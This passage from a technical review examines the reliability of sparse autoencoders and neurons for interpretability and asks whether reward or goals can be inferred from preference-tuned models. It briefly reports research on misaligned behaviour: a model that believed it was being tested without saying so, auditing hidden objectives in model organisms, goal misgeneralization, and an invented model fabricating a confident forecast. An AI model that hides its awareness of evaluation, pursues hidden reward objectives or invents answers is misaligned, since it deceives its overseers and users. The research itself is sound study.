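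Larger dictionaries overlapped less. They also tend to split one concept into several narrower features, and a narrow feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems among the known failures of SAEs, along with duplicate features and instability across seeds.

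Splitting affects any result that counts features. If a small dictionary has one feature for bold text and a larger one has four, the same increase in bold text changes one feature in the first and four in the second. So the share of active features that concern style, for example, depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides style.

More training data makes SAE features more consistent, but it takes a lot. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with versions trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched those of the full version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. But even the smallest run reconstructed activations almost as well as the full one, so good reconstruction is little evidence that another run would find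 the same features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries will agree in the limit of unlimited data if, among other conditions, there is a single best set of features to find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the most reassuring evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. They then removed random features from both groups, taking four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

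The unstable features occupy a limited set of dimensions that is much the same in every run. The researchers reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs tended to find the same plane in each run but split it into different features.

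If this holds in larger models, a conclusion about a group of related features is safer than one about a single feature. That would favor Bhalla and colleagues' use of clusters over Sinha and colleagues' choice of one feature per model.

Style features may be less stable, however. GPT-2's unstable features were more often about surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in the descriptions of 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. Ferrao and colleagues' main results rely on one dictionary per model, so it is unclear how many of their style features would reappear in a second run.

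Changing the type of SAE can reduce the problem. With the older L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the dictionaries explained 83% to 86% of the variance instead of 89%. The same penalty also produces spurious chat-only features in crosscoders, so stability alone isn't a good reason to go back to it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

To judge how much the missing variance matters, researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and calculate

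loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal prediction loss, L′ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing a layer can do so much damage that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the SAE recovers 98%, although a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 could separate a strong model from a much weaker one. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

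SAEs miss part of each activation, which is a particular problem for studying preference tuning because tuning can change behaviour through very small shifts in activations. Such a shift can easily be smaller than the part the SAE misses. When Minder and colleagues applied a crosscoder to a chat model, the part of the activations it missed mattered slightly more over whole responses than the part it reconstructed.

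The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda largely agreed with Bushnaq, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. After adjusting the features, researchers can add back the part of the model's activations that the SAE misses, as Ferrao and colleagues did. This keeps the model working normally, but the features still don't explain what the missing part contributes. They can measure that contribution by patching the missing part by itself.

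### Plausible features in an untrained network

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features still accurately predicted when the features fired, as earlier work on random networks had found. This is probably because an untrained network still passes along information about which token it received. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing.

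A description that fits a feature well is not evidence that the model learned the concept. Stability was a much better test here, since many features recurred across runs in the trained model but few did in the random one.

The corresponding control for preference tuning is a comparison in which there were no preferences to learn. Kassem and colleagues ran one version by comparing two identical models. A stricter version would run DPO on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels randomly assigned. If the analysis still showed more style features, something other than the labellers' preferences would be causing the result.

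### Matching dictionaries across training

An SAE trained before tuning has no feature for a concept that tuning created. The new concept may end up in the reconstruction error, or the SAE may represent it with a mixture of old features, which then seem to have changed. This problem seems to be worse in some models and layers than in others. Anthropic found that an SAE trained on one snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked about equally well on others, while Sun and colleagues' SAEs stopped fitting their reward models after layer 9.

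Training a new SAE on the tuned model avoids this problem but makes its dictionary hard to compare with the base model's. If two SAEs trained on the same Llama model share only 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between the base model's dictionary and the tuned model's is no evidence that tuning changed anything. The comparison needs a baseline, which is the overlap between at least two SAEs trained on the base model with the same amount of data.

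Starting both SAEs from the same random weights may help match their features, but it can also make the match look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for all its public Gemma SAEs. They think this probably explains why another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma so successfully.

### A punctuation feature that isn't only about punctuation

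One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study was automatically described as "Punctuation marks". They scored descriptions by having a language model use them to distinguish texts that activate a feature from an equal number that don't. This description scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. The most similar feature in another run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.44, responds to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its description scored 0.85. Such abbreviations often end in full stops, so the "punctuation" feature might also respond to citations, but the low score shows only that its label is wrong or badly incomplete.

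Suppose that a study of preferences includes a feature that fires strongly on colons and more weakly on words that introduce a conclusion, such as "therefore". The labelling model receives only the strongest examples and labels the feature "colons". The study then reports, under that label, how often the feature fires in a sample of preference pairs.

| Token | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Difference |
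|---|---|---|---|
| colons | 300 | 280 | +20 |
| "therefore" and similar words | 150 | 70 | +80 |
| all | 450 | 350 | +100 |

A feature labeled "punctuation" might activate 100 more times on chosen responses than on rejected ones, with 20 of those extra activations on colons and 80 on words that may be signs of an argument. Researchers who relied on the label would probably count all 100 as evidence of a difference in style. Ablating the whole feature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that removes its activations on colons and on the other words together. Ablating it only on colons, and then only on the other words, would reveal the mistake by separating their effects.

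Poor labels are common enough to matter. The average description in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries scored 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Sorting the descriptions into categories such as "style" or "honesty" also takes judgement, since a colon that introduces a list of steps could reasonably count as either presentation or content. Ferrao and colleagues checked the sorting using the same descriptions, so they couldn't have caught a wrong description.

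### Good reasoning, or a finished answer?

A feature can also have an accurate label but track something other than what the researchers are looking for. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from GRPO training, then trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as the model processed them.

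At first, some of the features seemed to separate the two groups well. The silhouette score measures this separation, and is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, but rose to 0.79 on a map of the solutions drawn from only the features that individually distinguished the groups.

But the high-reward solutions were also more often finished. Of these, 99% had a boxed final answer and all closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward solutions. A classifier given only these two facts and the solution's length reached an AUC of 0.70. One that used the words of the text, but not activations, reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions.

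The researchers then repeated the analysis with a general-purpose SAE trained without the rewards. None of its features passed their threshold for distinguishing the groups, and a map based on the 50 features that differed most between the groups scored only 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting and selecting features on the same data used to measure the separation, and that the groups differed mainly in whether the solution was complete.

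The evidence for overfitting is convincing. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the text classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the words and marks related to answers and structure. Some other difference in vocabulary must therefore also separate the groups, though that difference might come from one group having more finished solutions. The controls also tested the texts, not the SAE features. A more direct test would check whether the features still separate the two groups when all the solutions are finished and similar in length.

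Preference pairs could easily have the same confound. If a large model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected ones, the chosen responses may reach an answer more often. A feature that seems to track clear explanation might then track only whether a response reaches an answer. Limiting the difference in length, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, wouldn't fully solve this, because two responses of equal length can differ in whether they finish.

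### Should researchers go back to neurons?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons don't. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found that roughly 90% had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. Many apparent mixtures had grown from a single concept. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and notes that the percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single function.

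Some of the same researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire later studied another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features.

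A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read that many descriptions for every token, even if each one is accurate.

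*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron contributes only one concept, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

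They read these outputs with the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to find the words that an internal activation makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, and propose a version that leaves out most of these gradients.

Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features for studying fine-tuning. Each neuron is the same unit in the base and tuned models, so there is no dictionary to train or match. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used this correspondence to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned model organisms. In other tests, steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on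 labelled examples.

Preference tuning may be hard to explain in terms of neurons, though. In GPT-2, most of the neurons through which DPO reduced toxicity were barely active. Tigges and colleagues could remove similarly weak activations without much effect on the loss. Such activations may still carry much of what DPO changed, even if they matter little for predicting text in general. The models are very different, so testing this would require removing the weak activations from a DPO-trained model and checking whether the toxic text returns. An explanation based on neurons would also leave out the attention heads that make models follow a user's wrong suggestion.

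### Features as a source of hypotheses

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up a model's activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. This modest claim is enough for many uses in preference research, because a feature that suggests a hypothesis doesn't have to be the only possible unit if something other than the SAE can test the hypothesis. Movva and colleagues' features did well by this standard, since they predicted human choices more often than written rules did. So did Bhalla and colleagues' audit of Dolci, which led them to find a fall in refusals that ordinary safety benchmarks confirmed.

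Seed dependence is also less damaging here. If an SAE lacks a feature, researchers may miss a lead, but training several SAEs can recover some of those leads. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a dictionary from the ones that recurred most. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well. That would help a study that needs reproducible features. Someone looking for unusual habits might prefer to keep the rare features as well, though they would have to check more false leads.

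Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved in a similarly practical direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to explain a model's mechanisms fully to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved more achievable than a complete explanation, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on them, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

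*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that replaces the SAE's list of features with a passage of ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the tool helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

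This removes the need to label thousands of features and sort them into categories, but the text can still be wrong. The training rewards a description that lets the second copy rebuild the activation, even if a person would misread it. For instance, the two copies might come to use a phrase in a different sense from the one a reader would assume. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

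## Do changed features show that the model has an objective?

Suppose features for reassuring language fire more after preference tuning. One could conclude that training changed those features, that the model now behaves as if it maximised a reward for reassurance, or that it represents the user's calm as a goal and chooses words to bring it about. Each claim is stronger than the last and needs different evidence.

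Comparing features before and after fine-tuning can show that they changed, if their labels are accurate and the change is larger than the variation between reruns. To show that the policy behaves as if it maximised some reward, researchers need a reward that predicts its responses to prompts they didn't use to find that reward. To show that the model has a goal, they need to find an internal representation of the outcome it aims for, and show that changing this representation changes what the model does. Behaviour can also provide evidence of a goal. If reassurance starts to irritate a user, a model with the goal of keeping the user calm should try something else, whereas a model with only a habit of reassuring would keep doing it.

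### Every tuned model maximises some reward

The claim about behaviour is trivially true unless it restricts which rewards count. Suppose a policy π gives no probability to responses that its starting policy π₀ never produces, and score each response by π's implicit reward, β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. The usual training objective for a candidate policy π′ then simplifies to −β · KL(π′ ‖ π), which is at most zero and equals zero only when π′ is identical to π. The model is therefore exactly optimal for this reward, even if it was fine-tuned on random labels.

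Saying that a model maximises a reward is informative when the reward is simple, such as one that gives two points for honesty, and when it still predicts how the much more complex policy responds to new prompts.

### Why preferences leave the reward open

Even unlimited preference data don't determine a unique reward. As with the reward model's loss, adding any function of the prompt alone, g(x), leaves every comparison unchanged. It leaves the optimal policy unchanged too:

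π₀(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) + g(x)]/β) / [exp(g(x)/β) · Z(x)] = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Adding 100 points to every answer to a medical question would change nothing.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards are consistent with each of many kinds of data. In their setting, an agent acts step by step, much as a language model writes one token at a time, and each step has its own reward. Comparisons between complete sequences can't show which step earned the reward. For instance, adding a point for opening with "Sure" and subtracting it at the end of the response would leave every total unchanged.

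Noisy labels can reveal more about the scores behind labellers' choices than perfect labels can. If labellers always pick the better response, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit their choices as well as scores of 30, 2 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often labellers disagree about a pair also reveals the size of the gap between the two scores. Estimating the gaps this way requires many labels for each pair and noise of exactly the form the model assumes.

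Ambiguity does no harm when all the remaining rewards lead to the same best policy, as they often do if the environment stays fixed. It matters when a learned reward is applied in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reachable states there are very different, nothing can guarantee good results, because the learned reward for those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases. Unfamiliar prompts can pose the same problem for a language model.

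### Four pairs and a fifth prompt

In the following invented dataset, every chosen response is both honest and confident, and every rejected one is neither.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests pass? | No, two failed. | I think they probably did. |
| Did you read the whole file? | No, only ten pages. | I believe I read it all. |
| Are you a person? | No, I'm an AI. | I suppose I might be. |
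| Does my essay have enough evidence? | No, the second half has none. | Perhaps it does. |

Suppose the reward is a·h + b·c, where h is 1 for an honest response and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 for a confident response and 0 otherwise. In every pair, the chosen response's reward is higher than the rejected one's by a + b, so any two weights that add up to 2 give the same loss, about 0.127 per pair.

The fifth prompt is "Will this share price rise next month?" The honest answer is "I can't tell", and the confident answer is "Yes, by 10%", which the model made up. The honest answer now leads by a − b.

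| Reward | Lead on the four pairs | Lead of the honest answer on the fifth prompt | Chance of preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h | 2 | +2 | 88% |
| h + c | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2c | 2 | −2 | 12% |

More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. A penalty on large weights would favour h + c, but that would be due to the training method, not the labels.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes cases where a model trained on correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation, but its behaviour there fits a different goal from the intended one. All four labels in the example are correct, so the trained model would be such a case if it answered the fifth prompt with a fluent, invented forecast.

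Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The examples fit both that goal and the goal of asking only when necessary, because every expression in them had unknowns.

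Their example from preference tuning is less certain. Ouyang and colleagues' model, InstructGPT, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Training may have included few harmful requests, in which case "be informative" and "be informative unless it causes harm" would have fitted the data equally well. But labellers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. The feedback itself would then be at fault, as it is when a developer trains on Chatbot Arena votes that favour compliance with toxic requests.

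Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour and don't require the model to represent or want it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stronger concept, the internally represented goal, which can be an explicit reward model used for planning or a learned representation that plays a similar role. The Gopher example meets the behavioural definition, but a habit copied from the prompt would explain it just as well as a represented goal would.

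### Does training make reward the goal?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimisation target. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded response. If those computations concerned the user's question, training makes the model more disposed to work on such questions, even if the model never thinks about reward. *Two notions of a goal*, which discusses the argument, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the metric that measures its success. It also distinguishes learning from acting. Once training stops, feedback no longer changes the model, and only the dispositions it acquired in training affect its actions.

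An experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates the difference. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to change course.

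*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to Turner's view from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. The question is harder for language models because their pretraining text discusses rewards and reward models, so preference tuning could strengthen an existing concept of reward. The hidden-objective auditing game shows that a model can learn to pursue high reward-model scores when researchers train it to. The connection to reward is less direct in DPO, where nobody scores the model's own responses during training. Neither Turner's argument nor Gwern's shows what a particular chat model has learned.

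### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied it to Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters that they had trained to write less toxic text. They fitted a linear layer on a frozen language model so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text. The resulting rewards classified toxicity with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward used in training. They are useful for detecting toxicity, but their higher accuracy means they aren't exact copies of the original reward. The description of the training data also suggests that many of the sentences came from a labelled toxicity dataset instead of the tuned models, which would make this a weaker test of recovering a reward from behaviour.

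Eight versions of the smaller model's reward performed about equally well but gave very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded clean text. Some of this variety may not change the optimal policy, since giving clean text 10 points and toxic text 0 leads to the same optimal policy as giving them 0 and −10. Joselowitz and colleagues see the versions as different human preferences from which a developer could choose.

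*IR³* trains a separate network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the starting model. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward agreed with the original on 84% to 88% of pairs. According to GPT-4, new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original tuned policies, so they were nearly as good.

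*IR³* applies its sparse autoencoder to the reconstructed reward network, not to the policy. A feature for needless caveats in that network shows only that caveats help to distinguish the tuned model's responses. The paper aims only to find a reward that explains the change in behaviour, and it acknowledges that several rewards could do so.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They start with a broad distribution over the weights of a linear reward and update it with five rounds of data. They conclude from the distribution's shrinking volume that ambiguity about the reward is falling.

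This measure can mislead when two traits always occur together. In the invented dataset, more pairs would reduce the uncertainty about a + b, and so shrink the total volume, but leave a − b as uncertain as before. Bou and colleagues' approximation also treats the weights as independent, so a and b would both appear increasingly certain, although the data couldn't separate them.

Retraining a model on the inferred rewards gives stronger evidence. A policy trained on the reward from the first round produced broken, evasive text, but training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did. The inferred rewards can therefore work for detoxification, though these results don't show how they would behave on prompts that separate traits the training pairs had confounded.

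### Consistent choices without incentives

One can also look for an objective by asking a model to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models choose more consistently, with fewer cycles in which they pick A over B, B over C and C over A. A utility function, which gives each outcome a single score, also fits their choices better. The paper describes the result as an emergent value system that guides the models' actions.

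*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether the choices are that coherent. The study uses 100 "ladders", each a series of increasingly better versions of an outcome, and compares every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should favour the outcome more often as it improves, but the results cast doubt on whether models do. A model might prefer A to B, and an improved A to A, but still prefer B to the improved A.

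A model that chooses consistently between outcomes may still not do better work to bring about the ones it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, and fitted a utility function that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

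The models could have done better work, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when a direct appeal to try hard was added, and the appeal helped reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. Consequences could also affect quality, since work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated consequence. Perhaps the models didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real, and the harmful causes may simply have triggered trained reluctance. Earlier work that Zhou and Ackerman cite found that models' preferences predict some other behaviour, including refusals and advice about donations. Still, a utility function that fits a model's choices is not enough to show that the model works towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

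### Can internal evidence narrow the possibilities?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of how favourable a model finds a task. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a score for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87. They then added the probe's direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. Reversing the sign shifted the chance that the model chose the first task between about 1% and 99%. A random direction had no effect.

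The direction also seems to track more than the content of the task. By default, the probe scored benign tasks above harmful ones, but under a prompt for an evil persona it scored harmful tasks higher. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, given the same conversations, didn't reverse its ranking. This suggests that the direction represents what the current persona favours.

The ranking changes with the persona, which makes it harder to speak of a single objective for the model. The probe predicted the evil persona's choices much less well, with a correlation of 0.24. The probe's direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues studied finished chat models, so their results don't show whether preference tuning created the direction. Preference pairs compare answers to a single prompt, so they don't directly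 teach a model which task to choose.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered models with a positive or negative activation pattern in one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the models choose a zone. In seven open models, the pattern shifted later choices in the expected direction. The shift persisted even when the visible text was identical and only the stored internal values from earlier tokens differed. When the models could steer themselves, they regularly removed a negative state but didn't tend to create a positive one, whereas a model that simply maximised positive states would have done both.

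Internal evidence can also help distinguish an odd goal from a mistaken belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. In grids with a useless key, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This could mean that it was drawn to keys or had misjudged its position. Probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. But the prompt had told the model its goal, which makes this analysis much easier than finding a goal that training instilled.

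Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave fewer possible rewards than either does alone, if each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't. The theorem assumes that researchers know how a reward determines each kind of data. Nobody knows this for a network's activations, so the theorem supports combining activations with behaviour only by analogy.

The four-pair example shows how the combination might work. Ordinary text contains honest hesitation and confident lies, so a reward model could have separate features for honesty and confidence even though its preference data never separate them. Suppose ablating the confidence feature reduces the average lead on the four pairs from 2 to 0.2, and ablating the honesty feature reduces it only to 1.8. If the two contributions add up, a is 0.2 and b is 1.8. The honest answer to the fifth prompt should then trail by 1.6,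 which gives it a 17% chance of being preferred.

Researchers should check this prediction by scoring the fifth prompt, because the "honesty" feature might be mislabelled or another component might compensate for the ablation. Anyone who already suspects a confusion between honesty and confidence could write that prompt without looking inside the model. Features are more useful when they reveal a dependence nobody had thought to test, or when it is hard to write a prompt that separates the two traits.
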